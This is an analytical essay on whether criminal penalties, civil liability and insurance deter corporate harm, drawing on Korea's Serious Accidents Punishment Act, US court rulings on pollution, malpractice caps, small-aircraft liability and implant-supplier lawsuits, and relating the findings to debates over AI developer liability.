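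Official death counts continue past 2023. The figures below come from Daum's *Fewer workers die at industrial sites*, Financial News' *Deaths from occupational accidents rose by 16 to 605 last year* (2026) and Bizhankook's *A Construction Worker Didn't Come Home Again Today*. In construction, the size groups depend on project value.

| Year | Workplaces with 50 or more employees | Smaller workplaces | All deaths | Deaths in construction |
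|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 256 | 388 | 644 | 341 |
| 2023 | 244 | 354 | 598 | 303 |
| 2024 | 250 | 339 | 589 | 276 |
| 2025 | 254 | 351 | 605 | 286 |

Deaths at the larger workplaces hardly changed, with 500 in the first two years and 504 in the next two. There could still have been a modest effect that these counts don't show, because a yearly total of about 250 can easily change by 40 from one year to the next by chance alone.

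The official series also begins in the year the Act took effect, so it can't show a sudden improvement at that point. But an unofficial count puts all deaths in 2021 at 683, only 39 more than in 2022. If the Act had immediately cut deaths at large workplaces by a third, to 256, those workplaces alone would have had about 128 fewer deaths, so an effect of that size is unlikely.

The Act may not have caused even the small fall in deaths from 683 to 644. Deaths per 100,000 workers had already dropped from 7.86 in 2011 to 4.31 in 2021, according to Kang, and Parliament had also rewritten the main workplace safety law in 2020.

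In 2023, deaths fell by 15 at large manufacturing workplaces, which the Act covered, and rose by 14 at small ones, which it did not yet cover. That would suggest the Act worked, but the construction figures would suggest the opposite, since deaths rose by 7 on large projects and fell by 45 on small ones. A labour ministry official said workplaces not yet covered had driven the overall decline that year. Kang Tae-sun, a professor of safety management, thought the Act had stopped deaths from rising as employment recovered after the pandemic. But the recovery should have affected small workplaces too, and their deaths fell faster.

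The Act was extended to small workplaces in 2024. Herald Business' *National Assembly Library publishes data report on serious industrial accidents* (2026) reports that average annual deaths at the newly covered workplaces fell from 371 to 345, or 7%. But those figures match the averages for all workplaces with fewer than 50 employees, including those with fewer than five, which are exempt from the Act and accounted for 174 of the group's 351 deaths in 2025. The fall is also small enough to be due to chance.

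### How much the building slump explains

Construction deaths fell by 19% between 2022 and 2024, but building activity also fell. According to Bizhankook, construction starts dropped by about 24% in 2023 and another 6% in 2024, while construction employment fell by only 0.4% and 2.3%.

Whether construction became safer depends on the measure. Deaths per 100,000 construction workers fell 17%, from about 16.1 to 13.4, but deaths per 1,000 building starts rose 14%, from about 2.2 to 2.5.

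Construction starts exaggerate the slump at first, because people are still working on buildings begun in earlier years. Employment can understate it, because a worker with half as many shifts still counts as one worker. Hours worked on site would be a better measure than either. Even if building did become safer, the large projects that the Act covered did not improve the most in 2023.

The biggest builders had the most to lose from a prosecution, but their safety records do not seem to have improved either. The Asia Business Daily's *113 Workers Die from Industrial Accidents at Top 10 Construction Companies* reports 113 deaths at the ten largest firms between 2020 and 2024 and another 16 in the first seven months of 2025, and it finds no decline after the Act.

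### Few executives went to prison

Courts convicted the defendants in all of the first 22 cases they decided under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act, according to The Asia Business Daily's *86% of CEOs Violating the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Receive Suspended Sentences*. Nineteen cases ended in suspended sentences, and only three executives went to prison. The first was the head of Korea Steel, who received one year in April 2023. The other two received two years each in 2024.

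The three prison terms total five years, or less than four days for each of the 500 deaths at large workplaces in 2022 and 2023. The true figure is higher, because many cases were still open and some of those deaths probably involved no breach of the Act. Still, those early results would have given an executive little reason to fear prison.

Most of the fines were also small. Samgang S&C, a shipbuilding-related company, had to pay 2 billion won, but the other 21 companies paid an average of 63 million won ($42,000), or 1.3% of the maximum.

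In August 2025, the National Assembly Research Service, which advises the Korean parliament, published a review of all 1,252 cases under the Act. The Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee* reports that 917 of them, or 73%, were still unresolved. Courts acquitted 10.7% of defendants, compared with 3.1% in ordinary criminal cases, and suspended 85.7% of sentences, compared with 36.5%. The service's director, Lee Gwanhu, called for sentencing guidelines and a joint team of prosecutors, police and labour officials to clear the backlog.

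The number of people indicted rose from 12 in 2022 to 185 in 2025, according to Herald Business, although the later figure includes cases from small workplaces. Imprisonment remained rare. In October 2026, the labour ministry named 37 workplaces where convictions had become final in the first half of the year. Of the 39 executives and managers convicted, one went straight to prison and 36 received suspended sentences, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea's industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026).

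The heads of large companies seem to have been especially safe from punishment. In early 2025, a construction workers' union complained that no large builder with repeated fatal accidents had yet been punished under the Act. An employers' federation, which wanted a milder law, also complained that the heads of small and medium-sized firms were the ones being punished. The two organizations disagree about almost everything else in the Act, so their agreement here is fairly good evidence.

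### A failed threat or an empty one

These results could mean that executives believed they could go to prison and still did not, or could not, make their workplaces safer. The results could also mean that the threat was never credible, in which case the Korean data provide little evidence about the effect of a credible threat.

Companies took the threat seriously at first. The Asia Business Daily's *Companies Busy 'Expanding Safety Organizations' Ahead of Serious Accident Punishment Act Enforcement* describes firms enlarging their safety departments in 2021 to avoid becoming the first case. Builders appointed chief safety officers. If fear of prison were enough to prevent deaths, they should have fallen most around then, before the courts had shown how lenient they would be. Deaths fell only slightly in 2022, which gives this idea little support, although some improvement may have come in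 2021, before the Act took effect.

A year after the Serious Accident Punishment Act took effect, the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry surveyed 290 companies that had joined its webinar on the law. Choi's *4 Out of 10 Companies "Don't Know the Serious Accident Punishment Act"* reports that about four in ten did not understand it. Companies that never joined a webinar probably understood it even less.

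If the threat was never credible, deaths should fall as enforcement becomes stricter. Indictments rose fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025 while deaths at large workplaces stayed level, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But executives presumably fear prison more than indictment, and the chance of prison remained very low. Suspended sentences also carry a threat, and they seem to have deterred Italy's pardoned prisoners. But they threaten only people who have already been convicted, and most executives have never had a fatal accident reach court.

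Weak enforcement therefore explains the Korean results better than the idea that executives cannot be deterred. It is also a convenient explanation, since supporters of any failed penalty can say it was poorly enforced. Korean judges usually suspended the sentence even though the law set a minimum prison term of one year. Legislators elsewhere who copied the Act would have to explain why their own judges would act differently, especially towards respected executives who never intended to hurt anyone.

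Jeong (2026), a lawyer at a Korean firm, writes that the Korean Supreme Court's Sentencing Commission has begun preparing sentencing guidelines for the Act. The guidelines would not bind judges, but judges usually consult them. If prison terms become common and deaths then fall faster at covered workplaces than at exempt ones, there will be much stronger evidence that a credible threat of prison reduces deaths.

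### Documents for the boss

Even a credible threat of punishment can lead firms to produce paperwork rather than improve safety. About a month after the Act took effect, safety managers told The Asia Business Daily that they were spending their time on paperwork to protect the chief executive (*Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss*). One said that paperwork for headquarters was the only thing that had increased on his construction site.

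The law gives companies a reason to behave this way. To convict a chief executive, prosecutors must show that a failure of management caused the accident. A company can therefore protect its chief executive by documenting that the management system was in order, even if nobody on site follows it. Writing a procedure also costs far less than rebuilding a scaffold. Bizhankook reports that among 29 guilty verdicts by the end of 2024, courts cited missing procedures for identifying hazards in 24, missing standards for evaluating safety managers in 22, and a failure to provide or spend the necessary budget in only six.

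Complaints from a few safety managers can't establish how common defensive paperwork is, and written procedures can save lives if people use them. Official figures suggest that many firms adopted such procedures without much effect on deaths. The share of workplaces carrying out risk assessments rose from 33.8% in 2019 to 71.8% in 2023, though the increase may have begun before the Act.

In *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?*, Park and Hahn (2024) use game theory to study another obstacle. In their model, making employers and executives more liable does not guarantee fewer accidents, and the result depends on how much control employers have over their workers. For example, an employer who fears prison might install guardrails that would cut falls from 10 a year to 6. If workers then stop wearing harnesses because they trust the guardrails, falls might drop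 only to 9. An employer who can make workers wear harnesses would get the full drop to 6. The model shows that this can happen, but Korean accident data would be needed to establish whether it does.

The Act may also have taken money from other useful work. A study by Kyunghyun Kim and Sungmin Seo, reported in the Asia Business Daily's *Keimyung University Professor Kyunghyun Kim's Team Empirically Analyzes*, found that companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores fell significantly after the Act in industries prone to serious accidents, mostly in the environmental and social components. Kim and Seo attribute this to the cost of safety staff, certificates and consultants. But ESG scores don't measure spending, and they might have fallen in these industries because the Act drew attention to their accidents.

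### Why deaths fell in 2026

Korea's workplace deaths finally fell in 2026, dropping 20% to 366 in the first nine months from 457 in the same period of 2025, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026). The drop is too large to attribute to chance.

The Act is unlikely to be the main cause of the fall in deaths, because deaths also fell at workplaces it does not cover. The figures for the first half of the year come from The Asia Business Daily's *253 Workers Died in Industrial Accidents in the First Half* (2026).

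| Employees | Covered by the Act | Deaths, first half of 2025 | Deaths, first half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | No | 88 | 67 | −24% |
| 5 to 49 | Since January 2024 | 88 | 79 | −10% |
| 50 or more | Since January 2022 | 111 | 107 | −4% |

Deaths fell most at workplaces the Act did not cover and least at those it had covered longest. This pattern changed in the third quarter, when deaths at large workplaces dropped from 71 to 36. The Act had not changed, so something else must have caused the drop, or at least made executives take the Act more seriously.

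The labour ministry credits its inspections and prevention work, which focused on small workplaces. That would fit studies of ordinary crime, which offer stronger evidence that the certainty of punishment deters people than that its severity does. But the ministry is judging its own performance, and it increased inspections across the country, so there is no uninspected group for comparison.

Critics again point to the construction slump. The number of construction workers with employment insurance had fallen for 38 months in a row, according to *3분기 누적 산재 사망자 처음으로 300명대…지난해 대비 20% 감소* in the newspaper 세계일보 (Segye Ilbo). The ministry replied that the number of workers had dropped by only 4–5% and that the number of sites had risen. It added that deaths had gone up in 2025, when construction was also in a slump.

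The ministry has the better argument on this point. Construction deaths fell by 60, from 210 to 150. If they had fallen only in line with a 5% drop in workers, there would have been about 10 fewer. The Korea Times' *Korea's temporary jobs fall to 31-year Q3 low* (2026) reports a somewhat faster drop among daily construction workers, whose number fell by 28,000 from a year earlier to 381,000 in the third quarter. But even that drop, about 7%, would account for only about 15 of the 60. The slump could explain more if builders had mainly abandoned their most dangerous projects, which could not be seen from the number of workers.

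The improvement did not extend to every hazard. *산재 사망 역대 최저인데…화재·폭발 사망은 46% 늘었다* (이 [Lee], 2026) reports that deaths from falls dropped by 38%, but deaths in fires and explosions rose from 26 to 38, even though the number of these accidents fell from 21 to 17. At manufacturing workplaces with at least 50 employees, deaths from all causes rose from 55 to 72.

Inspections might prevent frequent, visible accidents without doing much about rare disasters. An inspector can see a missing guardrail from the street, but the cause of an explosion may lie inside a chemical process. The Korean figures are too small to establish this, because deaths in fires and explosions would have fallen slightly without a single factory fire in March that killed 14 people.

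### Fines, prison and regulatory sanctions

Research on other corporate offences gives little reason to expect a new criminal law alone to deter firms. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Compliance*, draws largely on a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. It concludes that passing new laws does not by itself deter corporate crime, and that imposing criminal sanctions, such as arrest and imprisonment, has inconsistent effects.

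Civil and criminal fines have somewhat better support, but they seem to work only when they are very high and only in the short term. Regulatory sanctions seem to deter individuals, but their effects on corporations vary greatly. The chapter finds that research has produced almost no conclusive recommendations.

Sanctions work better on individuals, which gives some support to holding executives personally responsible. But a regulator can ban or fine a manager without proving a crime, so this evidence does not show that the threat of prison would work as well. In Korea, having to prove a crime was part of the problem.

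The US federal mine-safety regulator raised its fines in April 2007, but at the existing rate of inspections, the higher fines do not appear to have changed how mines behaved. The reason is uncertain, but mine owners may have regarded a fine as the price of breaking a rule and found the higher price still worth paying.

Korea is about to try much larger fines. In September 2025, Labour Minister Kim Young-hoon complained that punishment had mostly meant small fines and suspended sentences, The Dong-A Ilbo reports in *Labor unions and employers clash over workplace safety rules* (2025). On 1 October 2026, parliament passed a bill, by 161 votes to 52, to fine companies up to 5% of operating profit if they break safety rules and three or more of their workers die within a year, according to The Korea Times' *Nat'l Assembly passes bill introducing profit-based penalties over workplace deaths*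 (2026).

For a company with an operating profit of 1 trillion won, the maximum penalty would be 50 billion won ($34 million). That is ten times the maximum company fine under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act and almost 800 times the average that 21 of the first 22 companies paid. The government's 2025 plan also included a minimum of 3 billion won, so that companies with little or no profit would still face a penalty.

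President Lee Jae-myung has argued that punishing people after an accident has little effect, and that a company that profits from neglecting safety should lose more than it gains. 세계일보's *산재 사망 첫 300명대… 강력규제 통했나* reports these remarks and an objection from Kwon Hyuk, a labour scholar, who warns that adding fines to the existing penalties could make companies scale back, and that fewer deaths in a shrinking industry would not be a real success.

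The new fine only partly follows the president's argument. It falls on the company that profits, but only after people have died. A company that neglects safety and has two deaths in a year owes nothing under this rule. The reform also introduces rewards for people who report safety violations, which could raise the chance of punishment before anyone dies.

The fine takes effect in the spring of 2027. If it deters, safety should improve most at companies that have recently had two deaths, because a third would expose them to the fine. Researchers will have to allow for regression to the mean, which they could measure from companies that had two deaths in a single year before 2026.

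## What changes in civil liability have done to safety

Civil liability relies on lawsuits for damages rather than the prosecutors and prison sentences on which Korea's law depended. People in the AI debate disagree about whether such lawsuits make companies safer. In a comment under Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball, who wrote the essay, claimed that a large body of research gives strong reasons to doubt that the threat of lawsuits gets companies to take precautions at all. He was writing about catastrophic risks, and the comment names no studies. An article in Lawfare argues that the prospect of damages can lead AI developers to adopt safer practices, but that regulation should be the main safeguard.

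The best tests of Ball's claim come from American laws and rulings that changed who has to pay for harm. Most of them reduced liability. If liability doesn't affect how companies behave, harm should stay the same when liability falls.

### When parent companies stopped paying

A parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts. It can therefore put a dangerous plant into a subsidiary and, if the plant causes harm, lose only what the subsidiary is worth.

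Toxic waste used to be a partial exception. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, even after the sites have closed. Federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for a subsidiary that could not pay. In seven of the eleven regional circuits, the parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary, and in some of those circuits it was liable if it only had the power to do so. In the other four, it was liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud.

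In 1998, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests for parent-company liability in *United States v. Bestfoods*. Since then, a parent company has been liable only if it ran the polluting facility itself or abused the corporate form. The ruling greatly reduced parents' liability in seven circuits and changed little in the other four, which makes it a natural experiment.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) uses the ruling in a difference-in-differences study of plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies between 1994 and 2003. It compares plants that had the same parent and released the same chemicals but were in different circuits. In the five years after the ruling, ground pollution rose 5–9% at plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. The rise was about 17% at plants with publicly traded parents. Releases of chemicals known to harm people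 increased about as much as releases of other chemicals.

Akey and Appel found that plants became 15–17% less likely to modify equipment or processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment hardly changed, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution. Investors also seem to have recognized the ruling's value to parent companies. Around the day of the oral arguments, shares in the parents with the most to gain rose by about 1% relative to other parents' shares.

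If a regional change in the economy or in attitudes to pollution had produced this pattern, emissions should also have risen at plants that had no parent company, but they did not. Emissions in the two groups of circuits had also followed similar trends before the ruling.

The study covers thousands of plants but only eleven circuits, and standard errors can be too small with so few groups. The result remained significant when Akey and Appel left out each circuit in turn, so no single region explains it. The exact percentages are less certain because nearly 85% of the observations showed no ground pollution, and percentage estimates can depend on how researchers treat zeros. Akey and Appel did get similar results with a different treatment.

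### When clean-up duties survived bankruptcy

Another ruling, *United States v. Apex Oil Co.* (2009), increased liability. Bankruptcy normally lets a company escape debts it can't pay, and its lenders share what is left. In this case, the appeals court for the Seventh Circuit (Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin) held that a company that had reorganized in bankruptcy still had to clean up its earlier contamination. In practice, this gave clean-up costs a stronger claim on a bankrupt company's money, leaving less for its lenders.

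Law professor Michael Ohlrogge found that companies operating only in the Seventh Circuit then cut their on-site toxic releases by 12–30%, mostly by disposing of waste more safely (NYU Law, *Better Living Through Bankruptcy*, 2024). Many of their lenders wrote stricter conditions about toxic waste into loan agreements. A lender can refuse credit or charge more for it years before anyone sues, which can make managers take a distant liability into account now.

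*Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities* tested for the same effect nationwide. After the ruling, financially stressed firms with the relevant clean-up duties saw their bond and share prices fall and their borrowing costs rise. These firms then did more to prevent pollution, and their emissions fell.

The finance scholar Laura Starks objected that the ruling was binding only in the Seventh Circuit. The researchers had raised their sample from 55 to more than 700 by including firms from the whole country. They claimed that other courts had quickly adopted the ruling, but Starks saw little evidence of this.

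Her objection matters for both studies. If other courts followed the ruling, firms elsewhere also faced more liability, and comparing them with Seventh Circuit firms would understate its effect. If other courts did not, something else may have caused the nationwide fall, such as the recession, which was hardest on weak firms. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022), which describes the nationwide study, gives a partial answer. Firms did not cut production or reduce emissions of chemicals that the ruling left out. A recession would probably have reduced both.

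### The firm that cannot pay

The *Bestfoods* ruling increased pollution mainly at subsidiaries close to insolvency. Shavell's 1986 analysis of judgment-proof injurers would predict this, because a firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause ignores the part it cannot pay for.

Suppose a firm worth $1 billion runs a project that could cause $100 billion of harm. If the worst happens, the firm loses its entire $1 billion, equal to 1% of the harm. Victims or taxpayers bear the other 99%.

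If the chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected harm is $100 million a year, but the firm's expected loss is only $1 million. A precaution that halves the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year. Under strict liability, it would save the firm just $500,000, so a firm that cares only about money won't take the precaution if it costs $10 million. Under negligence, the firm would pay up to $1 million for it, because a careful firm owes nothing, but that is still far too little. The firm also has no financial reason to make the accident smaller unless it can bring the harm below $1 billion, so it would gain nothing from an emergency plan that reduced the damage from $100 billion to $5 billion.

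Higher damages can't correct this, because damages of $1 billion already take everything the firm has. The EPA has faced the same limit. It claimed $4.8 billion in clean-up costs from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the EPA recovered only a fraction of each claim.

Ohlrogge's other study examined about 350 firms that went bankrupt. As they approached bankruptcy, their rate of excessive water pollution rose by 50% and their rate of serious violations by 80%. Pollution returned to its earlier level after they filed. Ohlrogge's explanation is that shareholders, who have little left to lose, control a failing firm until it files, and then creditors, who still have money at stake, take over. But a firm that is running out of cash may also be unable to afford repairs, so weaker liability may not be the only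 cause of the increase.

A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI proposes using punitive damages to make AI developers pay for risks too large to insure. A court would add them when a developer causes a smaller harm and can afford the damages. For example, if the same careless practice causes 1,000 small accidents for every $100 billion catastrophe, adding $100 million to the damages for each small accident would charge the developer for the catastrophe in advance. According to the commentary, estimating the risk of something that has not happened is a formidable challenge. The method also fails if the practice causes no small accidents before a catastrophe.

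### What insurance does to the incentive

Insurance can make a judgment-proof firm behave as if it could pay. In the example above, suppose the law requires the firm to insure against the full $100 billion. An insurer that priced only the expected harm would charge $100 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it. The precaution costs $10 million a year, so taking it would save the firm $40 million a year.

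| | Firm's yearly cost without the precaution | Firm's yearly cost with it, before paying for the precaution | Gain from the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Full insurance, premium depends on care | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Full insurance, same premium for everyone | $100 million | $100 million | $0 |

An insured firm takes the precaution only if its premium depends on how careful it is. If every firm pays the same premium, insurance removes even the small incentive that an uninsured firm had. A deductible, the part of each loss that the firm pays itself, restores some of that incentive, but only up to what the firm can afford.

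The firm would not buy such a policy voluntarily. It would pay at least $50 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $1 million or less, since most of the money would protect other people. Legislators would therefore have to make the insurance compulsory. The firm would then have to drop the project if it could not earn enough to cover the premium.

Insurers must also be willing to sell enough cover. If the largest available policy were $5 billion, the firm and its insurer together could pay $6 billion, and others would still bear 94% of the harm.

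*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, a paper by Amir, Chriki and Omer for a 2024 workshop on AI and access to justice, recommends insurance for companies that sell AI-generated legal advice. Many of these companies are young, with little money and thousands of users, so a single systematic error could cause more damage than they could pay for. Premiums and deductibles would depend on how well each service performs. This suits services whose errors are frequent enough to count. An insurer covering a once-in-a-thousand-years accident would have no comparable record of errors, and would need inspectors or engineers to judge how careful a firm was.

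### Caps on malpractice damages

The way American doctors are insured should weaken the deterrent effect of liability. Nora Freeman Engstrom noted in the legal review Jotwell in 2015 that most states require malpractice insurance and that a doctor's own claims record usually doesn't affect the premium. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six valid claims results in no compensation. On this evidence, cutting liability further should hardly change how doctors behave.

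Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped damages for noneconomic losses such as pain and suffering. In *The deterrent effect of tort law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) found that preventable hospital injuries became more common after the caps. In an earlier version, which Engstrom reviewed, they compared the five states with 26 that had no new caps and estimated an increase of 10–15% across a broad range of injuries. The UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022) cites 16% as the best available estimate.

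Zabinski and Black report an increase only in certain non-fatal injuries, not in deaths, after caps on damages took effect. The increase was gradual, as one would expect if hospitals slowly spent less on safety. Earlier studies often measured deaths just after a cap took effect, which might be why their results were mixed.

The evidence has weaknesses. Zabinski and Black identified injuries from hospital bills, which leave out many injuries. Only five states adopted caps, and the researchers accept that another change in health care there could explain the results, although the results were similar across the five. It is also unclear why insured doctors would respond to caps. Perhaps hospitals responded by spending less on checks and training. Doctors may also react to how threatening they believe lawsuits are, which can differ greatly from the real risk.

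Engstrom also raises the opposite possibility, that doctors who fear lawsuits may hide their mistakes, so nobody learns from them. If that were the main effect, injuries should have fallen after the caps, but they rose.

Research on births also suggests that the design of liability rules affects safety. Some states have limited joint and several liability, which lets a patient collect all the damages from any one defendant, often a hospital with more money than the doctor. The limits make doctors more responsible for their own share. The economists Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod found that this reform reduced caesarean sections and complications, according to Healthcare Economist's *Tort Reform and Birth Outcomes* (2008). Caps on damages increased complications in some versions of their analysis.

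So outcomes improved when doctors became more liable for their own mistakes, and may have worsened when damages were limited. The reforms also had less effect on high-risk births, where doctors have less choice about treatment. That supports the idea that liability influenced doctors' decisions.

### When owners of old planes lost the right to sue

Reducing manufacturers' liability made small aircraft safer. Until 1994, crash victims could sue the manufacturer of a plane built decades earlier. The General Aviation Revitalization Act then ended manufacturers' liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats that were more than 18 years old. The change applied immediately to about two-thirds of small planes.

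Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) compared accidents involving planes above and below the age limit, before and after the Act. Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. In a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok gave the main result as a 13.6% fall in the probability of an accident.

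The manufacturers had built these planes long before and no longer controlled them, so they can't have caused this fall, but owners and pilots could still change how they used the planes. In the 2008 working paper, Helland and Tabarrok found that the share of affected planes in active use fell by about 5%, and that night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds. Pilots were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

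In their working paper, Helland and Tabarrok estimated a somewhat smaller fall in accidents, about 11%, or roughly 0.8 fewer accidents a year for every 1,000 planes. Accidents fell by a similar amount among planes that turned 18 in later years. When they repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, they found no effect, so planes do not simply become safer at 18. In their narrowest comparison, between planes aged 17 and 19, accidents fell by about 15%, but the fall was not statistically significant.

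These results show that compensation can make the user less careful. They don't show that liability fails to make manufacturers careful, because the study deliberately holds manufacturers' care constant. If liability does make manufacturers more careful, the two effects work against each other whenever both the maker and the user can prevent an accident. Suppose, using invented figures, that manufacturers responded to liability by making planes 20% safer, but pilots responded by having 13% more accidents in any given plane. Accidents would still fall by about 10%, though with other figures they could rise.

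Liability can also cause harm by raising prices. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that liability costs for American makers of small planes rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and that this cut sales of new planes by 90%. People kept flying old planes or built their own. Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. A recession in the early 1980s could explain part of the lost sales, in which case liability caused less of the increase in the accident rate.

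*Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) makes the same point about other products. If liability raises the price of medicines and safety equipment, people buy less of them. A full estimate of liability's effect on safety has to include the people who did not buy these products because of the higher price.

None of this helps bystanders, such as people who live under a flight path or drink from a polluted river. They usually have little control over the accident, so a company that harms only bystanders can't rely on them to be more careful.

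### Harm that pays

A wealthy company may still cause serious harm if it expects to pay late or not at all. DuPont contaminated drinking water near its West Virginia plant with C8, a chemical it used to make Teflon. Drawing on internal documents disclosed in court, Shapira and Zingales (2017), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, argue that polluting made financial sense given the probable cost of being caught, and was not the result of ignorance or bad management. Akey and Appel cite the case as evidence that legal liability can fail to deter firms that are well aware of it.

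Suppose, for example, that a company saves $100 million by releasing a chemical instead of destroying it, and would owe $1 billion in damages if the victims sued successfully. If the company discounts future payments at 8% a year, a dollar it must pay in 20 years costs it about 21 cents today.

| Chance of paying damages | Cost today if it pays at once | Cost today if it pays in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
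| 100% | $1 billion | $215 million |
| 20% | $200 million | $43 million |

Polluting is profitable only in the bottom right-hand corner, where the company is unlikely to have to pay and any payment would come much later. Secrecy produces both conditions, because people who don't know that a chemical is in their water can't sue over it, and by the time they fall ill, they may struggle to prove the cause. The company usually knows the most about the danger and decides how much to reveal.

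Damages would have to reach about $2.3 billion to make the company stop. Courts could reach that amount by adding punitive damages to account for the low chance of a successful suit and interest to account for the delay, as long as the company could still pay. Requiring the company to disclose its emissions and test results early would help more directly, because it would make a suit more likely and bring it sooner.

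The plants in the *Bestfoods* study already had to report their toxic releases to the EPA each year, and could be punished for false reports. That may be one reason their pollution responded to liability.

### How much of the sceptical claim survives

Ball is right that some of the research is discouraging. In the 1970s, several places adopted no-fault car insurance, which reduces what careless drivers owe their victims. Engstrom counts nearly a dozen attempts to measure the effect. Some researchers found a marked increase in road deaths in New Zealand and Quebec. Others used data from American states and found no effect.

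But drivers are a poor guide to companies, because a careless driver risks dying in the crash whatever the law says about damages. A company that buries toxic waste puts other people at risk, so liability may be one of its few financial reasons to be careful. The evidence from toxic waste is also more consistent than that from cars. Pollution rose when *Bestfoods* reduced liability and fell after *Apex Oil* increased it. Akey and Appel also cite earlier research that found fewer environmental accidents under strict liability.

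For ordinary corporate harm, liability has improved safety where the company controlled the danger, someone could trace the harm to the company, and the company, its parent or its lenders stood to lose enough money to care. The effects are moderate, mostly between 5% and 30%, and the clearest appear in a single industry regulator's data on toxic releases.

Ball's doubts are better founded for catastrophes, which were his subject. These studies measured routine pollution, hospital injuries and small-plane crashes, which happen often enough for researchers to count. Legislators have no comparable record to show whether liability would prevent a $100 billion accident, and a firm that caused one could pay for only a small part of the damage.

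## What penalties have done to research and product development

A company that fears a penalty can make a dangerous project safer, or it can drop the project. The evidence on toxic waste and hospital injuries mostly concerns the first response. Dropping a project also removes its risk, but useful products may disappear along with dangerous ones. People may even give up lawful work that nobody wanted to discourage, which is known as a chilling effect. Legislators therefore need to know what kind of work a penalty affected and whether that work stopped or only moved elsewhere.

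### Lawsuits over five cents' worth of plastic

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Surgeons liked its implants until the devices began to break up inside patients and damage the surrounding bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, facing many lawsuits, and patients sought compensation from DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and could afford to pay.

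DuPont supplied about five cents' worth of material for each implant and had earned a few thousand dollars from them. Galasso and Luo (2019) recount in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* that DuPont then faced 651 lawsuits. It won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million. In the same period, patients with silicone breast implants sued silicone suppliers.

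DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In a survey for the device makers' trade association, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to supply implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as their main reason. Leaving the market cost suppliers almost nothing, because implant makers spent only 0.005% as much on polymers as other industries did.

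Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why suppliers left instead of raising their prices. Suppose the most any implant maker would pay for a unit of material is 1, and demand at price p is 1 − p. If each unit sold exposes the supplier to an expected liability of l, and making it costs nothing, the supplier's profit is

profit = (p − l) × (1 − p)

If l is the supplier's expected liability cost per unit, its most profitable price is (1 + l)/2, at which it sells (1 − l)/2 units. With no liability, it charges 0.50 and sells 0.50 units. If l is 0.50, it charges 0.75 and sells 0.25 units. Once l reaches 1, no price that a buyer would accept covers the risk, so the supplier stops selling to implant makers, who lose a material they need. Its other customers keep it in business.

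### What happened to implant patents

To measure the effect on invention, Galasso and Luo sorted 46,645 American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into 2,696 narrow categories. They counted a category as implant technology if at least 80% of its patents concerned implants, and used other medical devices for comparison. They excluded jaw and breast implants, because those products had failed and inventors might have abandoned them anyway.

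Before 1990, implant categories averaged 0.52 fewer patents a year than the other categories, and the two groups followed similar trends. From 1990 on, the other categories averaged 2.06 patents a year, so without the lawsuits implant categories should have averaged about 1.54. They averaged 0.98, 36% less than expected. The gap widened as more suppliers withdrew.

When Galasso and Luo left out everyone who patented in both implants and other devices, the estimated fall shrank only from 0.56 patents a year to 0.46, which suggests that firms switching from implants to other devices don't account for most of it.

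American firms' implant patents might also have fallen because patients lost confidence in implants, or because implant makers started to fear lawsuits themselves. Either would have affected foreign firms that sold in the United States too, but those firms could still buy materials from foreign suppliers. American firms' patents fell even relative to those of foreign firms, and the number of implant operations did not fall significantly relative to other procedures. The number of patents that non-American applicants obtained in Britain did not change significantly either, so foreign inventors do not seem to have taken over the work that American firms gave up.

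The study covers thousands of patent categories but only one shock to one industry, so it can't distinguish the effect of lawsuits from that of anything else that hit only American implant makers after 1990. Much of the testimony about shortages also came from companies that were asking Congress for protection. Still, the suppliers' announced withdrawals and the contrast with foreign firms make lawsuits the most convincing explanation.

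Useful work clearly fell, since patents declined at every level of quality, judged by how often later patents cited them. Applications to the Food and Drug Administration for implants in its highest-risk class, which includes devices that keep people alive, fell by about half in Galasso and Luo's preferred estimate. Some dangerous designs presumably disappeared too, but the study does not measure how many injuries this prevented. Suppliers could not easily tell a safe implant from a dangerous one, so they refused to supply either. Galasso and Luo estimate that patients and firms lost at least $4.1 billion a year, though this figure does not fully count the gain from fewer failures.

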